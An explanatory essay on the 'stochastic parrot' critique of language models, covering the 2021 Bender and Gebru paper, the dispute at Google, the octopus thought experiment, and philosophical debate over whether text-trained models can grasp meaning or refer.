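# The "stochastic parrot" critique of language models: what it claimed, how it has fared, and whether its defenders should revise it

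## Where did the phrase "stochastic parrot" come from?

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a large language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats speech without understanding it. The phrase comes from a March 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned against building ever larger language models and argued that such models produce text without access to its meaning. Emily M. Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020, when a dispute over the paper ended her employment there.

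The phrase has since become a general label for doubt about AI. As the models improved, some people accused those who use it of refusing to change their minds. Whether that accusation is fair depends partly on what the phrase first described, and therefore on how a language model works.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a list of words that might come next, each with a probability. Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, an explainer for the magazine *Science for the People*, use a model whose only training text is the English Bible. In that text seventy-five different words follow "In the", and the most common is "day". Part of the model's list might look like this (the percentages are invented for illustration):

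| Next word after "In the" | Probability |
|---|---|
| day | 30% |
| beginning | 12% |
| morning | 8% |
| midst | 6% |
| the other 71 words together | 44% |

To write something, a program picks a word from the list, adds it to the text and gets a new list from the model. A program that always picked the likeliest word would write "In the day" every time. Usually it picks one of the table's 75 words at random, weighted by probability, so "day" comes up in about 30 draws out of 100 and "beginning" in about 12. If it draws "beginning", it draws the next word from the list for "In the beginning". "Stochastic" refers to this random drawing. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "God" followed "In the beginning" half the time, "In the" would continue as "In the beginning God" with probability 0.12 × 0.5, or 6%.

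The oldest way to build such a table is to count word sequences. An n-gram model estimates the probability that "beginning" follows "In the" by dividing the number of times "In the beginning" occurs in a body of text by the number of times "In the" occurs. Engineers built very large models this way (one English model of the 2000s held 1.8 trillion n-grams), but the method fails for long contexts because most strings of ten words occur once or never. N-gram models therefore use only a few preceding words, usually five or fewer according to Bender and colleagues.

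A transformer calculates the table instead of looking it up. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn the preceding text into probabilities. During training, a program feeds it real passages, compares its predictions with the word that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The design's main novelty is attention, a mechanism that lets the calculation at each position draw on any earlier word in the window, weighted by a learned measure of relevance. By 2021 that window could exceed two thousand words. Because the network calculates the table, it also returns a usable one for a sentence nobody has written before, which a bare count cannot do. Strictly speaking, the units are "tokens", which Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes as words, parts of words or single characters.

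Bender and colleagues define a language model as any system trained to predict strings of text. Their definition covers both n-gram models and transformers, which differ in how much data they use and how far their influence reaches. Much of the later dispute is about whether these systems belong in one class.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a pure language model in this sense because it had learned only from string prediction. Today's systems go through a further stage, called post-training. In one version, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. In another, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour whatever text led to a correct result. Developers usually use this second method to build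 reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Many systems also accept images and can run a web search or a calculator. They still produce text one token at a time from a table of probabilities, but the table no longer reflects only what people tend to write next.

Salvaggio (2026), who likes the metaphor, goes through the paper's key passage line by line in *🎯🦜* and mostly defends it. He is least convinced by the claim that a language model produces text without any model of the reader's state of mind, because he sees training on human feedback as an industry "calibrating systems of text production to an imagined reader".

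### The 2021 paper

The authors wrote the paper in September and October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, for a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The newest model they discuss at length is GPT-3, which was then a few months old. The published version adds Google's Switch-C to a table of model sizes, which range from well under a billion parameters (Google's BERT has 340 million) to 175 billion for GPT-3 and 1.57 trillion for Switch-C.

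The subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", and much of the answer has nothing to do with understanding. It starts with energy and money. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that training one transformer emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The 284 tonnes covered an automated search through many candidate designs, and an ordinary training run uses far less energy. The estimate for the basic version of BERT was about the energy of a flight across America. But Bender and colleagues are mainly concerned with who bears the environmental harm. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people hit by floods in Sudan, to bear it for the sake of English-language models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

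Bender and colleagues next turn to the training text, which developers gathered from the web in quantities that no one could read or document. They argue that its size did not make it representative. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of GPT-3 then filtered a much larger crawl of the web by keeping the pages that most resembled GPT-2's. Another widely used dataset leaves out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues point out that such a filter also removes some of what gay and transgender people write about themselves. They use the term "documentation debt" for the situation where nobody documented a dataset at the start and it has grown too big to document later. They argue that developers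 should collect only as much text as they have the budget to document.

The paper cited evidence that biased text leads to biased models. Researchers had found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that models like GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. None of these models had been post-trained to suppress such output, so the findings describe what training on web text produces by itself. The paper also argued that a model reflects the language in use when its training data was collected, and that retraining is too expensive to keep up with social movements that change how people speak.

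Bender and colleagues also criticized the research field itself. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Researchers were putting a great deal of effort into raising scores on tests of language understanding, and Bender and colleagues held that the models were passing many of these tests by exploiting spurious cues, statistical accidents in the questions. If so, the scores were no guide to progress, and researchers would have done better to work on methods that capture meaning or that work for languages without terabytes of text.

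Finally, people who read a model's fluent text may assume that someone meant it and will answer for it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a case in which Facebook's translation software rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Because the case involved a translation system and a very short post, it shows more about people's trust in fluent output than about large models. The paper warns that such an error would be harder to notice in a longer, smoother passage. It also cites a study in which GPT-3 wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. A group could use such text to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters.

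The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in this part of the paper, which discusses why readers find sense in machine-made text. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and "without any reference to meaning". The phrase takes up very little of the paper. It draws on an earlier argument by Bender and Alexander Koller about an octopus that learns to imitate messages it cannot understand.

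### Earlier parrots

English speakers began calling the bird a "parrot" in the 16th century and soon used the word for people who repeat words without understanding them, according to a *Wall Street Journal* column by the linguist Ben Zimmer, reproduced in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*. "Stochastic" comes from a Greek word for guesswork. The theologian John Owen used it in 1662 for the power of conjecture, and statisticians adopted it in the 1920s.

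The parrot comparison entered the discussion of language models with GPT-3. In July 2020 the philosophy blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of short responses to the model by Zimmermann, Askell and seven other philosophers. One of them, Regina Rini, predicted that people online would soon stop checking whether they were talking to a human or to "an all-electronic statistical parrot". Rini was fairly generous to the model, which she saw as a statistical abstract of millions of minds, so that its words were in a sense ours. Justin Khoo's response was much closer to what Bender would argue. Khoo wrote that bots speak only as parrots do, because they string words together with no intention of communicating a thought, and concluded that governments may regulate the output of bots without limiting anyone's free speech.

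Bender coined "stochastic parrot" for the paper she and her colleagues were writing that autumn. So three people compared language models to parrots within a few months, and the wording that lasted was Bender's, which came with a full paper and soon a public scandal.

### The dispute at Google

According to the paper's acknowledgments, it had seven authors, and an employer required some of them to remove their names. In her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) lists all seven: herself, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The published version lists four, one of them thinly disguised as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

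Both sides agree that the dispute began when Google asked Gebru to withdraw a paper that she and other Google researchers had already submitted to a conference, as Fortune (2020) reported. According to NDTV, the alternative was to remove the Google authors from the paper, and Gebru says the company fired her for refusing to do either. On her account, summarised by Data Center Dynamics, she told Google that she would not retract the paper without further discussion and would otherwise resign after a suitable interval. At the start of December 2020, Google replied that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation with immediate effect and cut off her email.

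Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had resigned. In the email that VentureBeat quoted, Dean wrote that she had set conditions and had said that otherwise "she would leave Google and work on an end date". The two accounts differ less than the words "fired" and "resigned" suggest. In Gebru's, she offered to leave if conditions weren't met, and in Dean's, the two sides had yet to settle a leaving date. Google made the departure immediate. Between her offer and Google's decision, Gebru sent colleagues a sharp email about the company's record on diversity, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

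Dean had two objections to the paper. He said that Gebru had shared it a day before the deadline, when internal review required two weeks, according to AI News (2021). He also wrote that it ignored too much relevant research. In the example that Dice (2020) quotes, he said that the paper described the environmental impact of large models but passed over later work showing much greater efficiency. Gebru and members of her former team disputed Dean's judgment of the paper's quality, according to Fortune (2020). The published text does mention techniques for shrinking models and a movement for "green AI", though the draft that Google reviewed may have differed.

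Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest petition, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. On 19 February 2021, Google dismissed Mitchell too. That month the company closed its internal inquiry into Gebru's departure, and Dean outlined a plan to clarify how Google approves research papers. When the authors presented their work in March, UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021) noted that two of them said they had lost their jobs "for reasons that remain unsettled".

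The affair made the paper famous before the conference had accepted it. It also linked the paper's argument to a dispute about corporate power, and many people first heard of stochastic parrots as something Google had tried to suppress.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within days its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke implies that if human speech is also prediction from experience, the phrase does not distinguish people from machines. Bender thought Altman had missed the point entirely, according to *LLM?*, Tyson's notes to a podcast interview with her. In March 2023, Weil's long profile of Bender in *New York* magazine introduced her octopus thought experiment to general readers.

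By the end of that year the phrase was in use well beyond the paper. The American Dialect Society (2024), whose members vote on notable words each January, added a special category for AI. "Stochastic parrot" trailed "ChatGPT" by five votes on the first ballot but won the run-off, 147 to 130. It was also nominated for the overall Word of the Year, which went to "enshittification". The society defined it as a "large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text without having any understanding". This definition leaves out the training data and the question of who is responsible for a text, and it replaces the original's narrower claim about linguistic form with one about "understanding", a word with many meanings. Bender told Zimmer that people who expect language models to lead to human-level AI tend to hear the phrase as an insult to the machines.

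The phrase can now stand for a whole camp. In *Parrots vs. Sparks*, the Computer History Museum's public debate on whether chatbots understand, Bender faced Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI. "Parrots" referred to her side, and "sparks" to a 2023 paper of Bubeck's that saw "sparks" of general intelligence in a newer model. Teachers also argue over the metaphor, and *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) devotes a long interview to its influence on schools and universities. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (2026), Ray and Guest, themselves critics of AI, complain that much criticism now invokes some form of the parrot only to counter hype, and they want to restore a more exact use.

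Bender and Mitchell each published a clarification of the phrase in 2026. Even after reading Mitchell's closely, Salvaggio said he was growing "more disoriented" about the difference between what the paper claims and what people say it claims. He tentatively defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, but he suspects that the authors meant something broader.

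## What is the argument that a language model cannot understand?

The argument behind the parrot metaphor appeared eight months before the metaphor. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" here means that they reached this conclusion by reasoning about the training data, not by testing a particular model.

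### Form, conventional meaning and intent

Form, in Bender and Koller's usage, is anything about language that one can observe: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. People produce forms for a purpose, such as informing someone, asking for something or just being sociable. That purpose is the communicative intent, and meaning is a relation between forms and intents:

M ⊆ E × I

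E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents. E × I contains every possible pair of an expression and an intent, and M contains only the pairs (e, i) where people can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

People can use the same words with different intents. "It's cold in here" may be a request to shut the window, a complaint to a landlord or praise for a wine cellar. In all three uses, the sentence means that the place is at a low temperature. Linguists call this constant part the conventional meaning, and Bender and Koller write it as a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, where S is the set of conventional meanings. A listener uses C to get from the expression to its conventional meaning, then works out the intent from that meaning, the situation and a guess at what the speaker has in mind. The listener may have to infer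 a lot, as when a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" and wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

Intents are about things outside language. The intent behind "Open the window!" is about a window, but an intent can also concern something abstract or imaginary, such as a bank account or a hypothetical situation. Conventional meanings also connect to something outside language, because there must be some way to test them for truth against a model of the world.

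A pure language model trains only on members of E and never receives a pair (e, i) or (e, s). Bender and Koller conclude that the data do not hold enough signal to learn either M or C. A system that has learned neither cannot work out what someone meant by an expression. More text does not help, because it only adds members of E.

For a model like GPT-3, it is hard to dispute that the training data contain no pairs. It is doubtful whether the data therefore contain too little evidence about the pairs. People choose their words because of what they mean, so M affects which expressions appear and in what order. Bender and Koller accept this, describing the text that two people exchange as a projection of their intents into linguistic form. But they call it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone, and they use thought experiments to make that plausible.

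### The octopus, the Java code and the photographs

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at statistics, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict very accurately how B will answer A, and it has noticed which words occur in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

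O can handle small talk, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the building instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it could not build the catapult even if it had the materials. But it recalls that B often answered messages about similar-sounding objects with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A assumes that someone meant it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. A useful answer requires connecting the words to things and reasoning about what those things can do, and Bender and Koller say that O would fail at this.

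The story resembles the Chinese Room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle described in 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules from books. Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's and denies that anything in the room understands Chinese. Bender and Koller do not grant that the answers would be that good, because they think a system that has learned only form will eventually make mistakes that reveal its lack of understanding.

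Bender and Koller argue that listening for longer wouldn't help O, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. This assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to learning meaning. Since a transformer calculates its predictions, that assumption needs a separate argument.

The octopus has to be inventive as well as understand English, so Bender and Koller add two cases that isolate the link between form and meaning. In one, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, but the model is given only the code. Someone then asks it to run a program. In the other case, a system trains on English text and, separately, on a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two.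 Someone then shows it a picture and asks "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

They call both tests "ridiculous" and say that this supports their argument. Anyone who has learned what Java means can run code, and anyone who has learned what English means can answer questions about a picture. The tests seem unfair because the training left out what connects the forms to anything else.

"Climbing towards NLU" also appeals to how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it. Infants learning English can pick up the sound distinctions of Mandarin by spending a short time with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learn the name of an object more readily when they and an adult are both attending to it. These findings concern what children need, and they are weak evidence about a system that reads hundreds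 of billions of words, which no child does.

### What the argument allows

Bender and Koller exempt several kinds of data from their argument. If text comes with photographs, or with records of whether a listener understood, a system can learn meaning to the extent that the photographs or records reflect what the speakers intended. They also exempt labelled datasets, such as the common kind in which people mark whether one sentence follows from another. The labels show how the sentences are related in meaning, which the sentences alone do not, and a capable network might learn "some aspects of meaning" from them.

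Unit tests are a harder exception because they are part of the code. Programmers write these short tests to check that software works, and each one specifies the output a given input should produce. GitHub is full of them. Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn what Java means from unit tests, but only if a developer first equipped it to identify and interpret them. They would then count the system as partly grounded. They also grant that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", in the way that knowing grammar captures something about meaning.

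These concessions matter for current systems. In 2020 the definition of a language model covered any system trained *only* on string prediction. Bender and colleagues dropped the "only" a year later. Under the earlier definition, a post-trained chatbot is not a language model, and the argument does not apply to it. Under the later one it arguably is, but the argument still does not automatically apply, because post-training can add other kinds of information. Human ratings contain some information about what people wanted from an answer, and a reward for code that runs correctly supplies information about what the program does, which the Java case left out. Anyone who calls such a system a stochastic parrot based on the 2020 argument has to explain why these signals don't count.

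### From the training data to the output

The 2020 argument is about what a system can learn. In the section that introduces the parrot, Bender and colleagues instead discuss the text a system produces, which they write is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They say it cannot be, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine is unable to share thoughts.

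That reason has some bearing on intent and on the reader's state of mind, but no obvious bearing on a model of the world. A program that learns from tide tables may come to represent the cycle of the tides without ever sharing a thought with anyone. The conclusion about the world follows only with the further premise that a trained system cannot contain anything its training data did not contain. That premise is false as a general rule. Astronomers worked out gravity from records that held only the positions of bodies in the sky and the times, and statistical methods routinely estimate hidden causes from their visible effects.

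The sentence can be read more charitably. Bender and Koller had used "model of the world" in the sense common in linguistics, where it means whatever one checks a sentence against to see if it is true. If "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" used the phrase the same way in 2021, it was only repeating that nothing ties the model's words to things outside language. The sentence then has the same support as the 2020 argument and leaves open what structures a network builds internally. But many readers took it to deny that such structures exist, and the wording invites that reading. That denial is a claim about the insides of particular networks, which researchers have since examined.

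Bender and colleagues also had empirical support from the experiments on spurious cues. In one that Bender and Koller describe, BERT did surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but did no better than chance when the wrong answers contained the same telltale words as the right ones. This is good evidence that BERT had not understood the arguments, but it cannot show that a model trained on text could never understand them.

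### Can text carry traces of what it is about?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The most careful early reply was Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), which reviewed the debate soon after the conference. Some critics of the octopus story had asked whether humans aren't also vague about bears, and others had got a decent answer about bears from GPT-3. Michael thinks both responses miss the point, because the story was meant to illustrate what O lacks, not to serve as an exam. But the thesis is weak as a claim about behaviour. The claim is only that *some* test exists which a system trained on form would fail, so no list of passed tests could refute it.

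In Michael's next example, O is still underwater but has worked out where every colour word lies on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. It doesn't know what the scales measure. It then swims ashore, and A shows it what "light", "dark", "warm" and the other end points look like. O can now use "lavender" correctly, though nobody has ever shown it anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". If that is right, text supplied most of the structure, and a little contact with the world supplied the rest. Bender partly agreed in the conference chat, writing that with a "toe hold" somewhere, one could in principle get a long way on the structure of language.

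The unit tests in the Java case may be such a toehold. Suppose a file defines a function `square` and later contains the line `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`. After the comma, a model has to predict "49", and the dependable way to do so is to work out what `square` does to 7. No developer has to mark unit tests as special, because they are easy to recognize in the text and training rewards a model for using them to make better predictions. This is a strong answer to the condition Bender and Koller attached to their concession.

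Michael sees some merit in the thesis. Text also reflects what people find worth writing down, so "pigs fly" may be more common in print than "pigs walk". A model that predicts text well has learned what people tend to write, but that task does not distinguish true statements from popular ones. Anyone who wants true answers has to define truth for the system in some other way. On this view, the critics were right that string prediction is the wrong target, even if it teaches a model more about meaning than they allowed.

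In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied mathematically how much a learner could, in principle, get out of assertions. Their learner may pick any two expressions and any context, and ask whether the two have the same value there. Real text provides less information, since it contains only the assertions that people happened to write. The learner has to give each expression an internal code, so that comparing two codes always settles whether the expressions are equal in a given context.

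The task is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a property called strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one has the same value as the given expression. It stops at the first yes and uses that string's position as the expression's code. In a language of simple sums, "2+6" and "5+3" both lead to "8" and get the same code, while "2+7" leads to "9". The learner sorts the expressions correctly by value without ever having seen eight of anything.

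In most languages, the value of an expression can depend on where it appears. In ordinary code, for example, x can be 3 in one place and 5 in another. Merrill and colleagues prove that assertions are then not always enough. Their proof uses a family of languages that differ in one hidden constant, K, which is either a whole number or infinite. Each program in these languages tests whether some number n is smaller than K. The learner can try any finite number of values of n. Suppose that the largest value it tried was 1,000 and that the answer was always yes. K could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. Those two languages give different answers for n = 2,000, so the learner's codes must be wrong for one of them.

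The proof supports Bender and Koller less than it may seem. It requires the learner to make no mistakes over an unlimited range of cases. Merrill and colleagues point out that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find K by repeated halving, which takes about 20 questions for a limit of one million. Watching the programs run would not help the learner unless someone told it K, because any finite number of runs is compatible with both an infinite K and a large finite one. People also have only finite evidence, so they would face the same obstacle.

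The positive result does not apply to English either. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) proves that natural language is not strongly transparent, because swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a sentence is true. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both name Venus, but a person can believe something about one and not about the other. The mathematics therefore leaves the claim about English undecided, but it separates two abilities that the octopus story treats as one. If understanding a word means being able to pick out the object it refers to, Merrill and colleagues agree that a system without any contact with objects cannot do it. Whether such a system can reproduce the relations between meanings depends on the language.

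### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) question whether meaning is chiefly a tie to objects. "Justice" has no object one could point to, and "perpetual motion machine" could not possibly have one, yet both terms mean something. Even "postage stamp" is less tied to objects than it looks. A stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Nobody has all these cases in mind when learning the word, but we would still accept them as stamps because one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a word's meaning lies mostly in its conceptual role, that is, in how the concept relates to others such as "letter", "payment" and "delivery". Text contains a great deal of evidence about these relations.

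Some of these examples don't count against Bender and Koller, who define meaning by intents, which can be about imaginary things or abstract ones such as justice. The stronger part of the reply is about inference. Piantadosi and Hill describe text as a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts in thought. They point to a result from the study of dynamical systems that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional process from a record of a single changing number. Both sides call text a projection of something mental, but they disagree about whether a learner can recover the original from the projection. The answer depends on how much text there is and what the learner assumes, so the fact that the data are only form doesn't settle it. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that one has to examine how a system's internal states relate to each other. The computer scientist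 Ellie Pavlick took the same position in 2023, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Conceptual role theories have a well-known difficulty. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 whether someone who knows no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more unknown words. The learner might work out that one word stands to another as "light" does to "dark" and still not know what either is about. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) accepts that even these theories need some interaction with the world, but gives that interaction a limited role. On its account, pointing at a cat and saying "cat" mainly helps speakers coordinate their use of the word and does not create its meaning.

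### Reference inherited from other speakers

A different reply accepts that words must refer to things but denies that the speaker needs any contact with those things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) bases this reply on externalism, the view in the philosophy of language that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

They ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. His claim is false, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's, but it is a false claim *about Giuseppe Peano*, so Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which was wrong, and his beliefs fit Gödel better. His use of the name refers to Peano only because he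 picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

An example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam supports the same conclusion. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and behaves like water, has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets used the word "water" in the same way and drew the same inferences from it, but they were talking about different liquids. If so, conceptual role does not determine reference. The externalist reply therefore conflicts with Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that the right relations between concepts allow one to determine what a word refers to. One cannot simply combine the replies to the octopus argument, because they rest on different theories of meaning.

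A language model trained on the sentence that Luke read has had as much contact with Peano as Luke has. The forms in its training data have a history, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history can fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to it. This removes one reason for denying that a model's words refer, but it doesn't prove that they do. The model must also belong to the speech community in the relevant sense, which may require something like Luke's implicit intention to use the name as others use it. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than small children, who refer to things without any theory of what they are doing.

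They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has learned English through a screen. If Izzy writes that Peano proved something, most people would agree that he is talking about Peano. This makes it hard to insist that isolation from the world rules out reference. The case is less helpful on what it takes to belong to a speech community, because Izzy is a human being who writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out. A critic can say that we accept that Izzy refers to Peano because of these facts about him.

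This reply also proves less about understanding than it seems to. Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask only whether a model's words refer, whereas Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn the relation between form and meaning. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him. In the same way, a model's words could refer even if the model understood very little, and the octopus could be talking about coconuts without being able to recognize one.

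### The vector grounding problem

Harnad used his dictionary example against older AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. A neural network works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the same difficulty arises here, because if a model's vectors only record how words pattern with other words, it is unclear what could make any of them be about dogs. By 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so in the paper's version of the octopus story the castaways may never notice the switch. The prediction that O will slip up can then no longer support the intuition that O's messages mean nothing.

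Part of the confusion, in their view, comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five things:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, for the word "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | the representation of the word and actual dogs |
| Sensorimotor | the word and stored sights, sounds or movements |
| Relational | the word and other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of what they are discussing |
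| Epistemic | the word and a database of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Linking the word "dog" to a stored picture of a dog connects one representation to another, but it doesn't explain what makes the picture about dogs. They therefore think that giving a model images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

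Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution, which they restated in a 2026 post for the *Brains Blog*, has two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of intermediaries, and evolution, learning or training must have selected that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed. Text meets the information condition because people who live in the world wrote it. Post-training can meet the selection condition. When developers reward accurate answers, success depends on the facts, so training selects internal states because they track the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the claim only tentatively for models trained on text prediction alone, and find it most plausible in narrow domains such as board games.

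A reader of the post, Wolfgang Stegemann, objected that a thermometer's reading also correlates with temperature, yet the thermometer does not understand temperature. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière set a deliberately low standard and do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding, a mind or consciousness. They also contradict the 2020 argument less directly than it may seem, because their firmest claim is about post-trained models, whereas Bender and Koller restricted their argument to models trained only on string prediction.

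Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises a broader objection. Any account of referential grounding is itself a description in language, and on this view language can produce concepts about grounding but never grounding itself. This argument seems too strong, because a theory of digestion can correctly describe what stomachs do without digesting anything.

### The case from intentions

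*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) offers the best recent defence of the critics. It argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if they are produced with the right kind of intention, and that language models have no such intentions. This argument does not depend on what a model can learn from text.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an ambiguous sentence. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and takes her to mean the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita did not say something true, because she meant the animal. If that is right, her intention settles what she said even when every listener understands her differently. They then extend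 the point to all language, arguing that marks and sounds have no meaning in themselves and that the same ones could belong to endlessly many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention settles which set of conventions applies.

This challenges the idea that a model's words inherit their reference. If Sita repeats an ambiguous sentence she overheard, without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, her report gets its meaning from that speaker's intention. But when a model composes a new sentence about a bat, there is no earlier speaker whose intention could give it a meaning. The history of the word "bat" includes both the animal and the equipment. A defender of inherited reference would have to say that the surrounding text decides between them, but the example of Sita suggests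 that context can be overruled.

This position has the awkward consequence that if a chatbot writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", it has not made a false statement, because its outputs have no meaning and so state nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that the outputs are meaningless, and try to explain why they still seem meaningful and why people can learn true things from them.

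Their claim that models lack intentions is also less secure than their claim that meaning needs them. It rests partly on the premise that text-only training gives a model no information about the things words refer to. The unit tests and the colour words put that premise in doubt, and it does not cover systems trained on images. The claim also depends on what an intention is. Piantadosi and Hill count an utterance as intended if it arises from an internal representation of its meaning, and they think large models probably also do some rudimentary planning. If an intention is a state of that sort, researchers can look for it. Others hold that intending requires consciousness, or goals of one's own.

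In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues suggest a different way to distinguish communicative intent from control over a model's style or topic, which is to ask whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. By that standard, a model could plan every sentence it writes and still have no communicative intent, while a company that took responsibility for its chatbot's answers might supply that intent without changing the model.

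## Is the critique a claim that evidence could refute?

People use "stochastic parrot" to make two kinds of claim, and whether evidence could refute the critique depends on which one they mean. A useful reply from the octopus would count against the prediction that it could not help A against the bear. But no test score could show that a chatbot meets the accountability standard in the 2021 footnote.

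A definitional claim follows from how someone defines a word, so no observation of a system's performance is evidence for or against it. An empirical claim is one that an observation could count against. A normative claim is about what people ought to do or who ought to be held responsible for something.

### Bender's answer

In a May 2026 Medium post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender wrote that the phrase is a description, or a metaphor, and neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether a new model has refuted it.

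Bender is right in one sense, because a phrase on its own is neither true nor false. But applying a phrase to something makes a claim. "Tom is a bachelor", for example, is false if Tom has a wife. The 2021 paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" and also applied it to language models. Bender and colleagues wrote that, contrary to "how it may seem when we observe its output", a language model is a system that stitches together sequences it has observed. If a model does something else, the description is wrong about that model.

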